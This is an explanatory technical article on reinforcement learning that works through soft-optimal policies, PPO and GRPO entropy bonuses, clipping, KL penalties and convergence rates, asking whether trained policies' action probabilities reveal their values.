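# Entropy bonuses, clipping and entropy collapse in PPO: why trained policies are not soft-optimal

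## What is a soft-optimal policy, and what does PPO train?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The program's *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation, or *state*. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017, is a standard algorithm for improving a policy, and close relatives of it train language models to reason. The trained policies usually keep some randomness, so they can take different actions in the same state.

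A *soft-optimal* policy takes actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value, so anyone who knows the probabilities can work back to the values. Engineers often train PPO policies with an *entropy bonus*, an explicit reward for randomness. Whether the same inference works for these policies depends on how training changes their probabilities.

### The basic quantities

In a game with a single decision, going left gives a reward of 2, going to the middle gives 1, and going right gives 0. One policy goes left with probability 0.5 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.25.

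The *return* is the total reward from some point onward, usually with the reward at each later step multiplied by a further factor of γ, a discount slightly below 1. The *action-value* Q is the expected return after taking a given action and then following the policy. Here the game ends after one action, so the Qs are 2, 1 and 0. The value V of the state is the average of Q under the policy, so here V = 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.25. The *advantage* A is Q minus V, which is +0.75 for left, −0.25 for the middle and −1.25 for right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the same definitions for games of any length.

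Advantages are relative to the current policy. The middle has a slightly negative advantage here because this policy goes left half the time. Under a policy that nearly always went right, the same payoffs would give the middle an advantage of almost +1.

*Entropy* measures how random the policy is. It is the average of minus log probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The example policy has entropy 1.04, using natural logarithms. The maximum for three actions is log 3, about 1.10, which occurs when all three are equally likely. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy zero.

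### The soft-optimal policy in one step

If reward is all that counts, the best policy in this game goes left every time, and there is nothing random about it. Randomness becomes optimal once entropy itself earns something. Let τ, the *temperature*, be the price of a unit of entropy in units of reward, and look for the policy that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + τ H(π)

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve a slightly more general version of this with a short piece of algebra. Write down a candidate answer first:

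π_soft(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(a)/τ)

Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = τ log π_soft(a) + τ log Z. Put that in place of r(a) in the objective and it becomes

J(π) = τ log Z − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_soft(a))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_soft, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical, so π_soft is the only policy that maximizes J. Richemond and Maginnis (2017) derive the same unique maximum using convex duality in *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence*.

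At τ = 1, the soft-optimal policy for the example goes left with probability 0.665, to the middle with 0.245 and right with 0.090. It scores 2.41 on the combined objective, while always going left scores 2.00. The original 0.5/0.25/0.25 policy scores 2.29, and its shortfall of 0.12 equals its KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy, consistent with the formula. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At τ = 0.1, the policy goes left more than 9,999 times in 10,000, and as τ approaches zero, it approaches the ordinary deterministic optimum.

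The readability comes from dividing one probability by another. Z cancels, and the *log-odds* of two actions are

log(π(a)/π(b)) = (r(a) − r(b)) / τ

At τ = 1, the log-odds of left against middle are log(0.665/0.245) = 1, which is the difference between their payoffs. The log-odds of middle against right are also 1. In general, we can recover the payoff differences from the probabilities up to a common scale, and exactly if we know τ. Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change the probabilities, so we can't recover that constant even if we know τ.

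The original policy is more random than the soft-optimal one, but it fails this test because its log-odds between middle and right are zero, while the payoffs differ by 1. A soft-optimal policy's probability ratios must reflect the differences in payoff, and entropy alone doesn't measure whether they do.

### Many steps, and a reference policy

In a longer task an action also determines which states come next, and so how much entropy the policy can collect later. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, define the objective as the sum of reward plus τ times entropy over every state the policy visits. The optimum has the same exponential form, with soft versions of Q and V that refer to each other:

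Q_soft(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ V_soft(next state)]

V_soft(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/τ)

π_soft(a | s) = exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))/τ)

The second line is a smoothed maximum. As τ goes to zero, it becomes the ordinary maximum, and the recursion becomes the Bellman optimality equation.

To see what soft values add, suppose the middle no longer ends the game but leads to two doors, each with a reward of 1. With no discounting, the ordinary Q of the middle is still 1. Its soft Q at τ = 1 is 1 + log 2 = 1.69, because the objective also rewards the entropy of choosing between the two doors at random. The probabilities become 0.53 for left, 0.39 for middle and 0.07 for right. An observer who takes log-odds now recovers the soft values, which include the entropy of future choices as well as the rewards.

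Haarnoja and colleagues stress that this objective differs from merely raising entropy at the current step, which is all that PPO's entropy bonus does.

Training often starts from a policy worth staying close to, and then the cost falls on departures from it. Replace the entropy term by −τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref. The same algebra goes through and gives

π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

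with Z again whatever makes the sum one. A uniform reference brings back the plain entropy version, up to a constant. For language models the reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) applies the formula to whole texts and treats it as an update of beliefs, in which the original model supplies the prior and the exponentiated reward plays the part of evidence.

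The log-odds now have two parts:

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/τ

and the first can swamp the second. Suppose the reference policy in the one-step game takes left, middle and right with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. At τ = 1 the optimum is then 0.42, 0.55 and 0.03. The most probable action is the second-best one, purely because it was so common to begin with. Such a policy is still readable, but only by someone who has the reference policy and divides it out first.

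### The observer who reads values from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behavior. Ramachandran and Amir used an exponential form for it in 2007. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They used over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to infer what drivers care about when choosing a route. They assumed that a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and fitted the reward weights of features such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered. A model of Ramachandran and Amir's kind, which applies the exponential separately at each junction, matched 77.3%.

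Those two models give different probabilities when, for example, there are three equally good routes between two places and two of them share their first turn. The route-based model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The junction-based model splits its probability evenly between the two possible first turns, so the route on its own gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The two-door game above has the same structure, and the soft Q gives the right probabilities because it accounts for the number of options after each turn.

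*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extends the idea to environments with random transitions, where an agent cannot know the next state when it acts. It derives the soft recursion given earlier and uses it in reverse to infer reward.

Skalse and Abate group the field's usual assumptions about an agent into three. An observer can assume that the agent is optimal, that it is soft-optimal (which they call causal entropy maximisation), or that it is *Boltzmann-rational*. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q_opt(s, a)), where Q_opt is the ordinary optimal action-value and β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. This is the junction-based model in the taxi study. In a one-step problem it matches the soft-optimal policy with β equal to 1/τ. Over many steps the two differ,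 as the three routes show, but in both, the log-odds of choosing one action over another are a scaled difference in value.

The exponential form here is the observer's assumption. Ziebart et al. modelled cab drivers' routes with the distribution that matched the observed routes on average and assumed as little else as possible. They did not claim that the drivers maximise entropy. An observer of people has little else to go on, but we know the procedure that produced a trained policy's probabilities, so we can check whether it yields the exponential form.

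### One iteration of PPO

PPO alternates between gathering experience and learning from it. The description here follows Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

PPO first runs the current policy, held fixed as π_old, in the environment. In the original PPO paper's Atari experiments, eight copies of a game ran for 128 steps each, giving a batch of 1,024 decisions.

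PPO next estimates each decision's advantage. A learned *value function* V predicts the return from each state. The one-step surprise δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) is positive when the step went better than predicted. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of the surprises from that step on. The weights shrink by a factor of γλ per step, so later surprises count for less. The robot-control experiments used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

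Then the algorithm changes the policy. Let ρ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability under π_old. Multiplying ρ by the advantage and pushing the product up makes good actions likelier and bad ones rarer. If this goes on for many steps on the same batch, though, the policy can run far from the data that justified the change. So PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

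where the clip function holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. For an action with positive advantage the incentive to raise its probability vanishes once ρ passes 1.2. That is the upper clip, or *clip-high*. For an action with negative advantage the incentive to lower its probability vanishes once ρ drops below 0.8, and that is *clip-low*. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: if the probability of a good action has somehow fallen, the full push to restore it remains. Nor is the clip a hard wall, since updates from other samples can still carry a probability past the limit.

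PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where the initial random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The same algorithm without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39.

The full objective has two further terms:

clipped term − c₁ (V(s) − target return)² + c₂ H(π(· | s))

The middle term trains the value function, and the last is the entropy bonus, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues added "to ensure sufficient exploration". They did not present it as a way to reach a soft-optimal policy. They set its coefficient to 0.01 on Atari and left the bonus out of the comparison on robot tasks. On Atari, they made three passes over each batch in minibatches of 256, for a total of twelve gradient steps. They then discarded the data and started again with the updated policy as π_old.

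### Language models and GRPO

A language model fits this scheme with little change. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and an action as the next token (a word or piece of one). The environment only appends the token. The reward normally arrives once, at the end, for instance 1 if the answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 if not. Researchers report entropy as an average over the tokens of the sampled answers.

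The awkward part is the value function. It is typically another model about as large as the policy, and with a reward only at the last token it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token before that. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops it. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of answers, 64 in the original run, and scores each against the others:

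A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 16 of 64 answers to a prompt are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update therefore pushes down the probability of a sound step in a wrong answer, and only averaging over many samples can correct for this. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the prompt then contributes no gradient apart from the KL term.

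The other difference is the KL term. PPO for language models usually subtracts a penalty for diverging from the reference model from the reward at each token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO's standard form puts this penalty directly in the loss instead. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL coefficient of 0.04. Its objective keeps PPO's clipping and has no entropy bonus, so the soft-optimal formula with a reference policy is the natural comparison. In the iterative version of the algorithm, however, the reference is not fixed, because each outer round resets it to the current policy.

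### Two kinds of randomness

A soft-optimal policy solves an optimisation problem, so its probabilities depend on the values and τ, not on the starting policy. A PPO policy is the result of whatever updates were made before training stopped. In the one-step game, the policy had probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If one PPO iteration moves each action exactly to its clip limit, left rises by a fifth to 0.6, while middle and right, which both have negative advantages, fall by a fifth to 0.2. An observer who assumed the new policy was soft-optimal would conclude that middle and right have the same value, although one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.

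That is only one iteration in a toy example, and further training may make the two differ. This matters to an observer who infers reward from behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Both kinds of policy are random, and the log-odds of a soft-optimal policy reflect the values of its actions. Can the log-odds of a policy trained with PPO or GRPO be read in the same way?

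## Would a fully converged PPO policy with an entropy bonus be soft-optimal?

Even with exact gradients, perfect value estimates and unlimited training time, PPO with an entropy bonus would usually not converge to a soft-optimal policy. It would settle on a policy whose log-odds reflect ordinary action-values, whereas the log-odds of a soft-optimal policy also include the entropy that each action makes available later. The two policies coincide in one-step problems, but in longer problems they coincide only if all the actions in a state lead to equal future entropy.

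### Two gradients

In their paper on soft Q-learning, Schulman and colleagues call the usual bonus "naive" and the entropy-augmented return "proper". Write H(s) for the policy's entropy in state s, and ∇ for the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. For full returns, the two gradients at a step t are averages of

naive: ∇log π(a_t | s_t) × [Σ γ^d r_{t+d} − V(s_t)] + τ ∇H(s_t)

proper: ∇log π(a_t | s_t) × [Σ γ^d (r_{t+d} + τ H(s_{t+d})) − V(s_t)] + τ ∇H(s_t)

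The sums run over d = 0, 1, 2, .... Both gradients end with the same term, which raises entropy in the current state. Inside the brackets, only the proper version adds the entropy of later states to the return, so an action gains probability if it leads to states with many good options. V then has to predict this augmented return too. Schulman and colleagues compare a policy's departure from its reference to "mental effort". In those terms, the naive gradient penalizes the effort an action takes now but omits the effort it makes necessary later.

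The entropy of the current state also appears inside the proper bracket, at d = 0. It is the same whichever action the policy takes, so it has no effect on average. A common shortcut replaces it with −log π(a_t | s_t) for the sampled action. That term's average contribution to the gradient is already τ∇H(s_t), so the separate bonus counts it a second time. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this double counting to the proper gradient itself, but it arises only with the shortcut. In the paper's tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the double-counting version averaged −115, while a version that counts each entropy once averaged 4,994 with the same coefficient.

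### The fixed point of the naive bonus

Assume for now that the policy can set its probabilities in each state independently. Training stops when no small transfer of probability from one action to another would be uphill. A little more probability on action a is worth Q(s, a) in reward, and it changes the bonus by −τ(log π(a | s) + 1). At the fixed point the total must be equal for all actions, so

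Q(s, a) − τ log π(a | s) = a constant for the state

Averaging both sides over the policy shows that the constant is V(s) + τH(s). Moving V(s) to the left gives

A(s, a) = τ [log π(a | s) + H(s)]

and therefore

π(a | s) = exp(A(s, a)/τ − H(s)), which is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016) derived this result in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* and used it to estimate Q from a policy's probabilities.

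The formula has the same form as the soft-optimal one, but here Q is the ordinary action-value of this same policy, meaning the expected reward after the action with no entropy added. In a task that ends, we can find the fixed point by working backwards. The last decision is a one-step problem, so its probabilities are soft-optimal. We use the average reward under those probabilities to compute the probabilities for the decision before it, and so on back to the start.

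In the earlier one-step game with payoffs 2, 1 and 0, the naive fixed point is therefore the soft-optimal policy. If the middle action leads to two doors instead, the soft-optimal policy takes it more often, but the naive fixed point does not change because the middle action still earns exactly 1.

### Ten actions against one

The gap is easier to see in a more lopsided example, where action L leads to a state with ten actions and action R leads to a state with only one. Each action in those two states gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and τ is 0.1.

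After L, the optimal policy under the entropy-augmented objective picks uniformly at random among the ten actions, for a value of 1 + 0.1 × log 10 = 1.23. After R there is no choice to make, so the value is 1. The soft-optimal log-odds of L against R are therefore 0.23/0.1 = 2.3, or odds of 10 to 1. Under the naive bonus, both actions have Q = 1, so the odds are 1 to 1.

The 10 to 1 does not depend on τ. To see why, split the soft action-value into reward and entropy, as Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, do. If F(a) is the expected future entropy after action a, the soft-optimal log-odds are

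log(π(a)/π(b)) = [Q(a) − Q(b)]/τ + F(a) − F(b)

where Q and F both belong to the soft-optimal policy. The temperature scales only the reward part. So a very small τ makes the policy nearly greedy wherever rewards differ, but it does nothing to the preference for L.

This qualifies a result from O'Donoghue and colleagues, who show that the Q-values at the naive fixed point nearly satisfy the Bellman optimality equation when τ is small, with an error of at most τ/e times the number of actions. Soft Q-values approach the same optimal values as τ falls. But log-odds are differences in value divided by τ, so if the gap between the two sets of Q-values shrinks only in proportion to τ, the two policies' odds stay just as far apart.

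For small τ, the naive fixed point is closer to the Boltzmann-rational model, in which log-odds are proportional to differences in *optimal* Q. In a finite problem with fixed payoffs, the policy's Q approaches the optimal Q faster than τ approaches zero, so the policy's odds converge to the Boltzmann-rational odds.

If R's reward is 1.2 instead of 1, the soft-optimal policy still takes L more often, by 1.35 to 1, but the naive fixed point takes R more often, by 7.4 to 1. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, built a task with this kind of reversal. The policy first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, where the policy picks a second number and gets a reward of 1 if it is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. A positive number leads to a bad state, where every choice gives a reward of −1. They compared PPO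 with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that counts future entropy as reward, at a temperature of 1. PPO converged on negative first numbers and SAC on positive ones.

By the soft recursion, the soft-optimal policy puts about 58% of its probability on the bad half, because the bad state leaves the second choice completely free. A naive entropy bonus at the same temperature would put about 88% on the good half, so the reversal does not come from PPO's lack of entropy as such.

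SAC and PPO differ in many other ways, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison within SAC. They trained one value network with entropy and one without, and used the values without entropy wherever the two differed greatly. This mostly corrected the policy's mistakes on a simulated car and a simulated quadrotor, where SAC had been doing worse than PPO. On other tasks, such as Hopper (a one-legged jumping robot), SAC did better than PPO, and they say the same distortion got it past poor local solutions.

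They also prove that, in a task with continuous actions, adding states can give the soft-optimal policy any chosen distribution at a chosen state without changing the ordinary optimum. So even if a policy is truly soft-optimal, we can infer rewards from it only if we know how much entropy follows each action.

Writers often group the two kinds of entropy together. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) lists the SAC and PPO bonuses as examples of action entropy. Both formulas do measure action entropy at each step, but this grouping doesn't show whether the return includes it.

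### The same split in language models

The distinction between naive and proper entropy bonuses also applies to KL penalties. When PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, the return includes penalties for later departures from the reference model. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, where it applies only to the current token.

Suppose two first tokens are equally likely under the reference model. After the first, the reference model reaches a correct answer half the time, and after the second, only one time in a hundred. Correct answers earn 1 and the penalty coefficient is small. The proper optimum is close to the reference model's own distribution over correct answers, so it favors the first token by 50 to 1. With the penalty in the loss, training makes both continuations almost always correct. Both tokens then have Q close to 1, so their odds stay near 1 to 1, as in the reference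 model. The second continuation needed a large correction, but this doesn't affect the choice of the first token.

### What clipping and shared parameters change

With exact gradients, PPO's clipping does not move the fixed point. Each iteration starts with the new policy identical to the old one, so every probability ratio is 1, which is inside the clipping range, and the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. If that gradient and the gradient of the entropy bonus cancel, the policy does not change, so the ratios stay at 1 and clipping never takes effect.

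The advantages at the naive fixed point are not zero and balance the entropy bonus only on average, so a finite batch will usually push the policy off that point, and clipping can then have an effect. The soft optimum is less sensitive to sampling. If the advantage includes future entropy and −τ log π for the action taken, it is exactly zero for every action there. In a deterministic task with perfect value estimates, even a very unrepresentative batch therefore doesn't move the policy.

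Neural networks depart further from the derivation, because changing the probabilities in one state also changes them in others. O'Donoghue and colleagues say that the exponential formula is unlikely to hold exactly in this case, though it may hold approximately if the network is flexible enough. They describe the fixed point as a regression, in which the network finds a locally best fit of τ log π to the Q-values. States that the policy visits often count for more in this fit than rarely visited ones.

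### Advantage normalisation changes the temperature

An observer who accepts the naive formula still needs τ to turn log-odds into rewards, and the obvious candidate is the bonus coefficient in the training configuration. Published coefficients are small. Choe and Kim used 0.01 and 0.001 for their PPO baselines, Wang and colleagues used between 0.0005 and 0.01 for the one-step bonus, and *DTC* (2023) used 0.0035 to train its robot controller.

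These numbers are often not temperatures in units of reward, however. PPO implementations commonly standardise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation σ. With a coefficient c, the fixed-point condition becomes

A/σ = c [log π + H], so τ = cσ

The effective temperature is the entropy coefficient c times the spread of the advantages. If c stays at 0.01 while the spread falls from 5 early in training to 0.5 later, the temperature falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

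GRPO normalises rewards separately for each prompt, so its temperature differs between prompts at the same point in training. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 for a prompt the model gets right half the time, and 0.22 for one it gets right 95% of the time. An entropy coefficient of 0.01 would give a temperature of 0.005 on the first prompt and 0.0022 on the second. A KL penalty in the loss scales the same way, so DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04 gives temperatures of 0.02 and 0.009. The same reward difference therefore produces different log-odds depending on how hard the prompt is.

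There is also a feedback loop, because the spread shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. Take a prompt with a one-token answer, either right or wrong, and let p be the probability of the right one. The reward and the bonus balance when

log(p/(1 − p)) × √(p(1 − p)) = 1/c

The left side never exceeds 0.66, so there is no solution unless c is above about 1.5. Without normalisation, a coefficient of 0.5 would hold the policy at log-odds of 2, or 88% correct. With normalisation, the same coefficient doesn't prevent the policy from approaching certainty. This result is exact only for very large groups. In a finite group, the answers are sometimes all correct and give no reward gradient, which restores a balance point, but with 64 answers and a coefficient of 0.01 it lies at log-odds of almost 800.

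This affects PPO less because it usually pools many states in one batch, so one state can become nearly deterministic without much effect on the overall spread. But the pooled spread then sets the temperature in unrelated states.

### Gaussian policies with one spread for every state

In robotics, an action is usually a list of continuous numbers, such as joint torques, which the policy samples from a Gaussian distribution. The network computes the mean from the state. The standard deviation can also be a network output, or it can be a separate trained parameter that is the same in every state (*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, 2020). PPO usually uses a separate parameter. *REFINEPPO* (2026) describes this as the standard parameterisation, and the *DTC* controller also uses it.

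A policy like this cannot be soft-optimal in general, whatever objective trains it. The entropy of a Gaussian is log σ plus a constant, where σ is now the standard deviation of the action. It doesn't depend on the mean, so the bonus puts no pressure on the mean at all and simply pushes σ up. (It does affect the mean if the designer squashes actions into a bounded range and includes the squashing in the entropy.)

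Suppose that near the best action in state s, the Q-value falls by ½k(s) times the squared distance from that action. The distribution proportional to exp(Q/τ) is then a Gaussian with variance τ/k(s), so it is narrower in states where the same error lowers Q more. If the policy uses one σ for all states, its variance at the fixed point is τ divided by the average of k(s) over states.

For example, a robot might spend half its time on open floor, where k = 1, and half on a narrow beam, where k = 9. At τ = 0.1, the exponential form gives a standard deviation of 0.32 on the floor and 0.11 on the beam, while the shared value is 0.14. Anyone who uses the spread to judge how much mistakes matter will wrongly conclude that they matter equally on the floor and on the beam.

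Engineers have reasons to use one spread for all states. *InsertAnything* (2026), on a robot that fits parts together by touch, points out that with a state-dependent spread any change in the force readings directly changes the policy's entropy, and that a shared spread removes this dependence. Wang and colleagues compared the two designs over five seeds, and the shared spread scored better on all three of their simulated robots, averaging 4,994 against 2,622 on HalfCheetah, 3,105 against 1,504 on Hopper and 3,846 against 3,055 on the four-legged Ant. They acknowledge that the shared spread makes the policy less interpretable.

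### Why similar scores don't settle the matter

Schulman and colleagues tested both gradients on Atari games with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm that has no clipping. They set τ to 0.01 and trained for 320 million frames with three random seeds. They used hyperparameters tuned for the naive version and did not retune them for the proper one. The proper version scored the same or possibly better.

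The distinction may make little practical difference to scores, but a score is an average of rewards, so it is a poor measure of the odds between actions of similar value. In the ten-actions example, both policies earn exactly 1 in every episode, although one takes L ten times as often as R and the other takes them equally often. Comparing the policies would require their action probabilities in the same states, and the Atari experiment reports only returns.

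Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PPO itself. Their average scores, with entropy coefficients in brackets, were:

| Task | No entropy term | One-step bonus | Entropy in the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,919 | 3,888 (0.001) | 3,846 (0.0001) |
| Hopper | 2,387 | 2,696 (0.0005) | 3,105 (0.001) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,255 | 3,292 (0.01) | 4,994 (0.135) |

The standard deviations are large, between roughly 800 and 2,000, so only the HalfCheetah gap stands out. But the two entropy terms have very different coefficients there, and Wang and colleagues say that finer tuning might improve the one-step version. Most of the difference in averages comes from how many seeds got stuck in poor solutions. On HalfCheetah, the best seed with a one-step bonus scored slightly higher than the best seed with entropy in the return, 6,049 against 5,897. The results are therefore evidence about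 exploration more than about the policies the two objectives converge to.

### Putting entropy in the return

An on-policy algorithm like PPO can use the proper objective. *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposed a way to do this for PPO and its predecessor TRPO, and found it important to lower the temperature during training. Wang and colleagues' version, Soft PPO, modifies an existing PPO program by adding −τ log π to the reward at each step and removing the separate entropy bonus.

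Long episodes make this harder because each extra step adds more entropy. Choe and Kim show the problem in a small grid world where the shortest path to the goal takes 10 steps. With entropy added to the reward, a temperature of 0.002 gave an almost deterministic policy that took 10.03 steps on average. At 0.003, the policy took 148 steps.

To fix this, they estimate future entropy using a separate value function with its own, lower discount factor. With an entropy discount of 0.9, the average path was 10.65 steps at a temperature of 0.003 and 11.84 at 0.004. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, they used an entropy discount of 0.8 and got a mean normalised score of 0.54 on unseen levels, compared with 0.42 for PPO with an ordinary entropy bonus.

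The naive and proper objectives correspond to different values of the separate entropy discount. Setting it to zero gives the one-step bonus, and setting it equal to the reward discount gives the standard soft-optimal target. At 0.8, the odds in the ten-actions example would be 10^0.8, or about 6.3 to 1. The policy that did well on Procgen used this value, so it was trained toward a target between the two.

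All these studies measure success by reward. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing soft-optimality in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*. They train policies to build objects, such as molecules, piece by piece, and to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. With suitable rewards at each step, the soft-optimal policy at τ = 1 samples from exactly this distribution. On small problems they know the target distribution, so they can measure how far the trained policy is from it.

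The Ent-PPO method uses advantages that include future entropy, and subtracts the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one with a weight of exactly 1. PPO computes its advantages once per batch, so the entropy they include is the old policy's and becomes outdated as the new policy changes. The KL term is meant to correct this. On the small problems, Ent-PPO matched or beat the established methods for this kind of sampling. Removing the KL term made little difference with 4 passes over each batch, but with 16 or 32 passes the policy levelled off further from the target. Removing the clipping instead was harmless at 4 passes, but made training unstable at 8 and caused it to fail at 16 and 32.

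## How long would training need to reach its entropy-regularised target?

The strongest theoretical case for soft-optimal policies comes from training with entropy in the return. With exact gradients, gradient ascent converges to the soft-optimal policy, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. But the exponent contains the probability of the policy's least likely action. At the small temperatures engineers use, training would therefore take astronomically long to reach the target wherever one action is much better than another.

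### A fast rate with a small constant

The convergence result comes from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). The policy has a separate parameter θ(s, a), called a *logit*, for each action in each state, and takes actions with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)). The log-odds of two actions are therefore the difference between their logits. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every step uses the true gradient.

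Without an entropy term, the shortfall in expected reward from its optimum shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps. In a one-step problem with K actions that start out equally likely, the shortfall is at most 5K²/t at a step size of 2/5. Mei and colleagues also prove that following this gradient can't converge faster than 1/t. With entropy in the return, the shortfall in the entropy-augmented objective shrinks like exp(−Ct) for some constant C. This is called a *linear* rate because each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error.

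Entropy regularisation speeds up convergence by making the gradient larger near the optimum. A small gradient step improves the objective roughly in proportion to the squared length of the gradient. Without entropy, the gradient is roughly proportional to the shortfall g, so g falls at a rate proportional to g² and shrinks like 1/t. With entropy, the gradient is at least proportional to the square root of g, so g falls at a rate at least proportional to g and shrinks exponentially. The gradients differ because reward alone is highest when the logits are infinitely far apart, and the objective flattens as they separate, while the entropy term creates a rounded peak at finite logits.

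For one-step problems, Mei and colleagues track the error in the policy directly. They take τθ(a) − r(a) for each action and subtract the average over actions. The result is zero exactly when all the log-odds equal reward differences divided by τ. Each step multiplies the length of this error vector by at most

1 − τ η min π(a)

where η is the step size and min π(a) is the current probability of the least likely action. The result requires τη to be at most 1, so even with the largest permitted step the guaranteed progress per step is only min π(a).

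That probability must become tiny for the policy to reach its target. With rewards between 0 and 1, the soft-optimal policy can give its worst action a probability of about exp(−1/τ), so the number of steps in the guarantee grows like exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01. Mei and colleagues propose a two-phase schedule that trains with entropy until the best action is the most likely one, then switches entropy off. Their bound on the first phase is also of order exp(1/τ) steps.

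These are upper bounds, so training could in principle be much faster than they guarantee. We can check this in a simple problem with two actions.

### Two actions, solved exactly

Let D be the difference between the two rewards, p the probability of the better action and z its log-odds against the other. The gradient of expected reward with respect to an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage. For the better action this is p(1 − p)D, and for the worse one it is −p(1 − p)D. Measure training time T as step size times number of steps. If the steps are small, the log-odds grow at the rate

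dz/dT = 2p(1 − p)D = D/(1 + cosh z)

Starting from even odds, this integrates to

z + sinh z = D T

Once z is above about 3, sinh z is close to exp(z)/2, and z is roughly log(2DT). The log-odds therefore grow with the logarithm of the reward gap. Multiplying the gap by ten adds about log 10 = 2.3 to the log-odds, whereas in a Boltzmann-rational policy it would multiply them by ten.

At T = 1,000, which is 2,500 steps at a step size of 2/5, gaps of 1 and 0.1 give log-odds of 7.59 and 5.24, a ratio of 1.45. The expected reward still lost to the worse action, D(1 − p), is about 0.0005 in both problems. Plain gradient ascent slows down once there is little left to gain by avoiding the worse action, however bad that action is.

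An entropy bonus changes the equation to

dz/dT = (D − τz)/(1 + cosh z)

so the log-odds now head for D/τ and stop there. (In a one-step problem it makes no difference whether the bonus is the naive or the proper kind.) For τ = 0.01, the results are:

| Reward gap D | Log-odds at T = 1,000, no bonus | Log-odds at T = 1,000, with bonus | Target D/τ | Time to reach 90% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
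| 0.01 | 2.69 | 0.99 | 1 | 510 |
| 0.03 | 3.95 | 2.64 | 3 | 1,150 |
| 0.1 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 10 | 242,000 |
| 1 | 7.59 | 7.53 | 100 | 6 × 10³⁹ |

The exponential is real, but it depends on the gap. When two actions differ by no more than a few multiples of τ, training gets close to the soft-optimal odds in reasonable time, and an observer could infer the gap from those odds. For large gaps, the bonus has hardly any effect by T = 1,000, and the log-odds still depend on how long training has run. An observer who took the last two rows as soft-optimal would conclude that one gap was 1.6 times the other, when it is actually ten times the other.

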